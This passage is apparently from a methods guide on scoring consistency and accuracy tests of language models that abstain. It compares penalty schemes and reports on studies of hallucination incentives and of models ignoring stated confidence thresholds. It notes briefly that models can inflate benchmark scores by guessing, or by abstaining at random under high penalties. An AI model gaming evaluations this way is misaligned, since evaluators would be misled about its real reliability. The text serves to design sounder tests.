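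Assumptions can narrow the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of these methods, recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one contributes. For the ten pairs, a tester could report:

| Assumption about the incomplete pairs | Range |
|---|---|
| None | 50% to 90% |
| They would agree no more often than the complete pairs | 50% to 83% |
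| They would also agree at least half the time | 70% to 83% |
| They would agree exactly as often as the complete pairs | 83% |

The assumption in the second row is plausible if the model tends to abstain where it is unsure. The third row's assumption holds on average for yes-or-no questions if the model answers the two wordings independently, with the same probability *p* of saying "yes" to each, because the probability that the answers match, *p*² + (1 − *p*)², is never below one half. This assumption can fail if one wording pushes the model towards "yes" and the other towards "no". The last row gives the same score as the drop rule, so the drop rule depends on the strongest assumption in the table.

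Sorting non-answers by cause also helps. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) estimated how common HIV was in Malawi from a survey with missing results. Some results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved. The researchers assumed these causes were unrelated to HIV status, and treating those results separately narrowed the range of possible estimates.

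Suppose a consistency test has 100 pairs, of which 50 agree, 10 conflict and 40 are incomplete, 20 of them because of a server fault. If the fault affected pairs at random, the tester can drop those 20, which narrows the range of possible consistency scores from 50%–90% to 62.5%–87.5%. It is harder to justify dropping pairs because a reply hit a length limit, since long replies may be more common on hard questions.

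A model that says "I don't know" may have no underlying answer, whereas a person who misses an HIV test still has an HIV status. So the range is best read as the scores the model could have got if it had answered everything, and forced answers are imperfect evidence of belief.

### Putting a price on contradiction

A tester who needs a single number can charge for contradictions. Let agreeing pairs earn one point, contradictory pairs lose *L* points, and incomplete pairs earn nothing:

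priced score = (agreeing pairs − *L* × contradictory pairs) ÷ all pairs

If *c* is the coverage of pairs and *q* is the share of answered pairs that agree, this becomes:

priced score = *c* × (*q* − *L* × (1 − *q*))

A model that never answers scores zero. Answering beats silence when the part in brackets is positive, so *q* must exceed *L*(1 − *q*), which rearranges to:

*q* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

With *L* = 2, answering is worthwhile if more than two-thirds of the answered pairs agree. The same test applies to each question. A stable question adds a full point, while an unstable one that agrees half the time loses half a point on average (0.5 − 2 × 0.5). The expected scores for the 100 questions are:

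| What the model does | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 2 | *L* = 4 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Abstains on the 40 unstable questions | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Abstains on a random 40 questions | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *L* = 2, abstaining on the unstable questions raises the score from 0.40 to 0.60 and abstaining at random lowers it to 0.24, as a tester would want. At *L* = 0, the formula is the same as the failure rule and rewards guessing.

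The protection disappears when the penalty is high. Random abstention multiplies the expected score by coverage, which brings a negative score closer to zero. At *L* = 9, a model can improve from −1.00 to −0.60 by skipping questions at random. Testers should therefore report, beside every penalized score, the zero that a model would get by abstaining on every question.

The formula also treats a "yes" paired with a "don't know" the same as two "don't know" replies, so it can't detect when a model answers one wording but not the other. It also gives full credit for repeating a wrong answer.

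### The same idea applied to accuracy

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a price on wrong answers and adds that the test should state the price in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. That penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

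As with contradictions, a penalty of *L* makes answering worthwhile when the probability is above *L*/(1 + *L*). But here the probability is of being correct, so a mistake loses points even if it is confident and repeatable.

The argument for the change is that ordinary accuracy gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

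*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters that the prompt states the scoring rule. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini declined most questions, so it was wrong on only 20.8%, but it was right on 16.0% and therefore ranked below o4-mini on accuracy. When the prompt set no penalty for wrong answers and told the models to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% while o4-mini's stayed at about 20%, so the original accuracy gap came from how often each model guessed.

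The researchers then tested a filter much like the ones that distort consistency scores. Each model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary accuracy, the filter lowered the scores of all four leading models, and GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of one point, the filter raised all four scores, and GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30. This use of agreement isn't circular, because the score depends on the correct answers.

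All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the filter, each still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 and would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test with a stated penalty is less like ordinary use.

### Do models follow a stated price?

Moon tested whether small open models abstain more when the stated threshold rises. When the prompt told models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the average abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without that instruction, the rate fell by 5.5 points, although under the rule it should have risen. Small changes in wording had more effect than the threshold. At a 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

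A flat rate isn't proof that a model ignores the rule. A model that gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right would abstain at every threshold. Moon's other results make that explanation less likely to be the whole story. Without the extra line, the models treated an average of 13.5% of questions in a way that no fixed set of beliefs could justify, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one. (Noise could cause some of these reversals, and the stated threshold might itself change a model's confidence.)

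Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was right, used known results to convert its response into a probability, and withheld the answer if that probability fell below the threshold. With this method, the models answered 46% of questions at the 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, whereas the models using the "I abstain" line answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. But the conversion didn't always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on one trivia set and used it on another that included more obscure subjects, the system scored worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by never answering.

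These models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the leading models in Kalai's study did respond to the threshold. For a consistency test, it is safer to give every model the same prompt, apply the penalty when scoring, and test any instruction about contradictions in a separate experiment. If a tester does state a penalty in the prompt, measuring coverage at several penalty levels will show whether the model responded to the number or only to the mention of abstaining.

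### Which price, and for whom?

Zhang and colleagues point out that any single score must give abstention some value, even if that value is unstated. Accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the rate of wrong answers among all questions counts it as a right one, and accuracy minus that rate puts it halfway between. The consistency rules also give abstention a value. Even the drop rule in effect gives each incomplete pair the average score of the complete pairs, which is 0.83 in the ten-pair example.

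Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposes publishing results over a range of prices, so that readers can use the one that fits their own cost of failure. To show the effect, the paper rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models. Four of them are below, with scores per 100 questions and ranks out of eight:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong answers cost 1 | Wrong answers cost 2 |
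|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 (1st) | −53.5 (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 (6th) | −83.4 (6th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 (2nd) | −43.3 (3rd) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 (4th) | −32.9 (1st) |

Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first at the higher penalty even though it was right on less than a quarter of the questions it attempted. It lost fewer points than the others because it answered fewer questions. All eight models scored below zero at both penalties, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher than any of them. Random abstention at *L* = 9 has the same effect, and rankings among negative scores are weak evidence of ability.

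Ravikumar disagrees with Zhang's group about whether models need equal coverage to be compared. Ravikumar argues that they don't, because once the score for an abstention is fixed, the total score is a valid ranking of what each model did. Zhang and colleagues object that a difference in total score may reflect only a different amount of abstention. Each is right for a different use. Someone choosing a product cares about how it will behave as sold, including how often it abstains, so a total score that counts abstentions is suitable. A researcher who wants to know which model has steadier beliefs needs equal coverage, since otherwise a cautious model can look steadier only because it answered fewer questions.

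No calculation can determine the right penalty, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false statement about how many people an elevator can hold. Contradictions vary in the same way. Two different film recommendations are harmless, but two different doses for the same patient could be dangerous. Whitehead and colleagues also say that how much an error matters depends on the use, and they reported their results at penalties of 1, 10 and 100.

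An average can also hide which users get more abstentions. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that abstains on medical questions in Swahili. Abstaining may be right if the model lacks the knowledge, but not if it abstains more in Swahili on questions it could answer just as well in that language as in others. Ravikumar therefore recommends reporting abstention by group, along with accuracy on attempted questions of similar difficulty. The equivalent for a consistency test is to report coverage and agreement for each language and subject.

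### Asking for the answer in another form

Asking a different kind of question can sometimes recover a belief that a model never expressed, which scoring alone can't do. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models on multiple-choice questions using six scoring schemes from school and university exams. One scheme let the model abstain to avoid a penalty, another had it cross out every option it thought was wrong, and another had it spread probability over the options.

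The paper then compared each model's ordinary answer with its replies under two of the schemes. A model contradicts itself if it picks an option in the ordinary test and later crosses that option out, or if it picks one option but gives another a higher probability. Within a model family, larger models and those that reasoned before answering were generally more consistent on these checks.

Asking a model to cross out wrong options makes it harder to hide inconsistency by abstaining. Suppose a model says "I don't know" when asked which network first aired *Seinfeld*, but crosses out every option except NBC. The second reply commits it to NBC, and testers can compare that with its other answers. A model can still avoid committing by crossing out nothing, and Llama 3.1 models tended not to eliminate options. A conflict between formats may also mean that the model misunderstood an instruction,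 so testers should report these conflicts separately from conflicts between rewordings.

### What to report

The raw counts are the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate every score in this section from them. In the ten-pair example, five agreeing pairs and one contradiction give a score of (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3, when the penalty per contradiction is *L* = 2. Dividing agreements by contradictions gives the penalty at which answering no longer scores higher than abstaining, which is 5 here. With so few pairs, this threshold is sensitive to a single result, and replacing one incomplete pair with a contradiction would lower it to 2.5.

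| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Counts of agreeing, contradictory, mixed and double non-answer pairs | Hiding the effect of the scoring rule |
| Coverage of questions and of pairs | Mistaking silence for agreement |
| The lowest and highest possible scores | Treating missing answers as known |
| Agreement at equal coverage, with confidence taken from other replies | Ranking models by how little they answer, or scoring a filter on its own criterion |
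| Priced scores at several values of *L*, with zero for never answering | Presenting a ranking that holds at only one price, or praising a score that silence would beat |
| Refusals, abstentions, premise rejections and unfinished replies, counted separately | Reading a policy or a length limit as doubt |
| How the tester recognised non-answers, and the result under a second method | Reporting a difference that comes from the coding |
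| The exact wording of any instruction or option to abstain | Mistaking the effect of a prompt for caution |
| Coverage and agreement by language and subject | Hiding a group of questions that the model rarely answers |
| Accuracy, where an answer key exists | Rewarding a model for repeating the same mistake |
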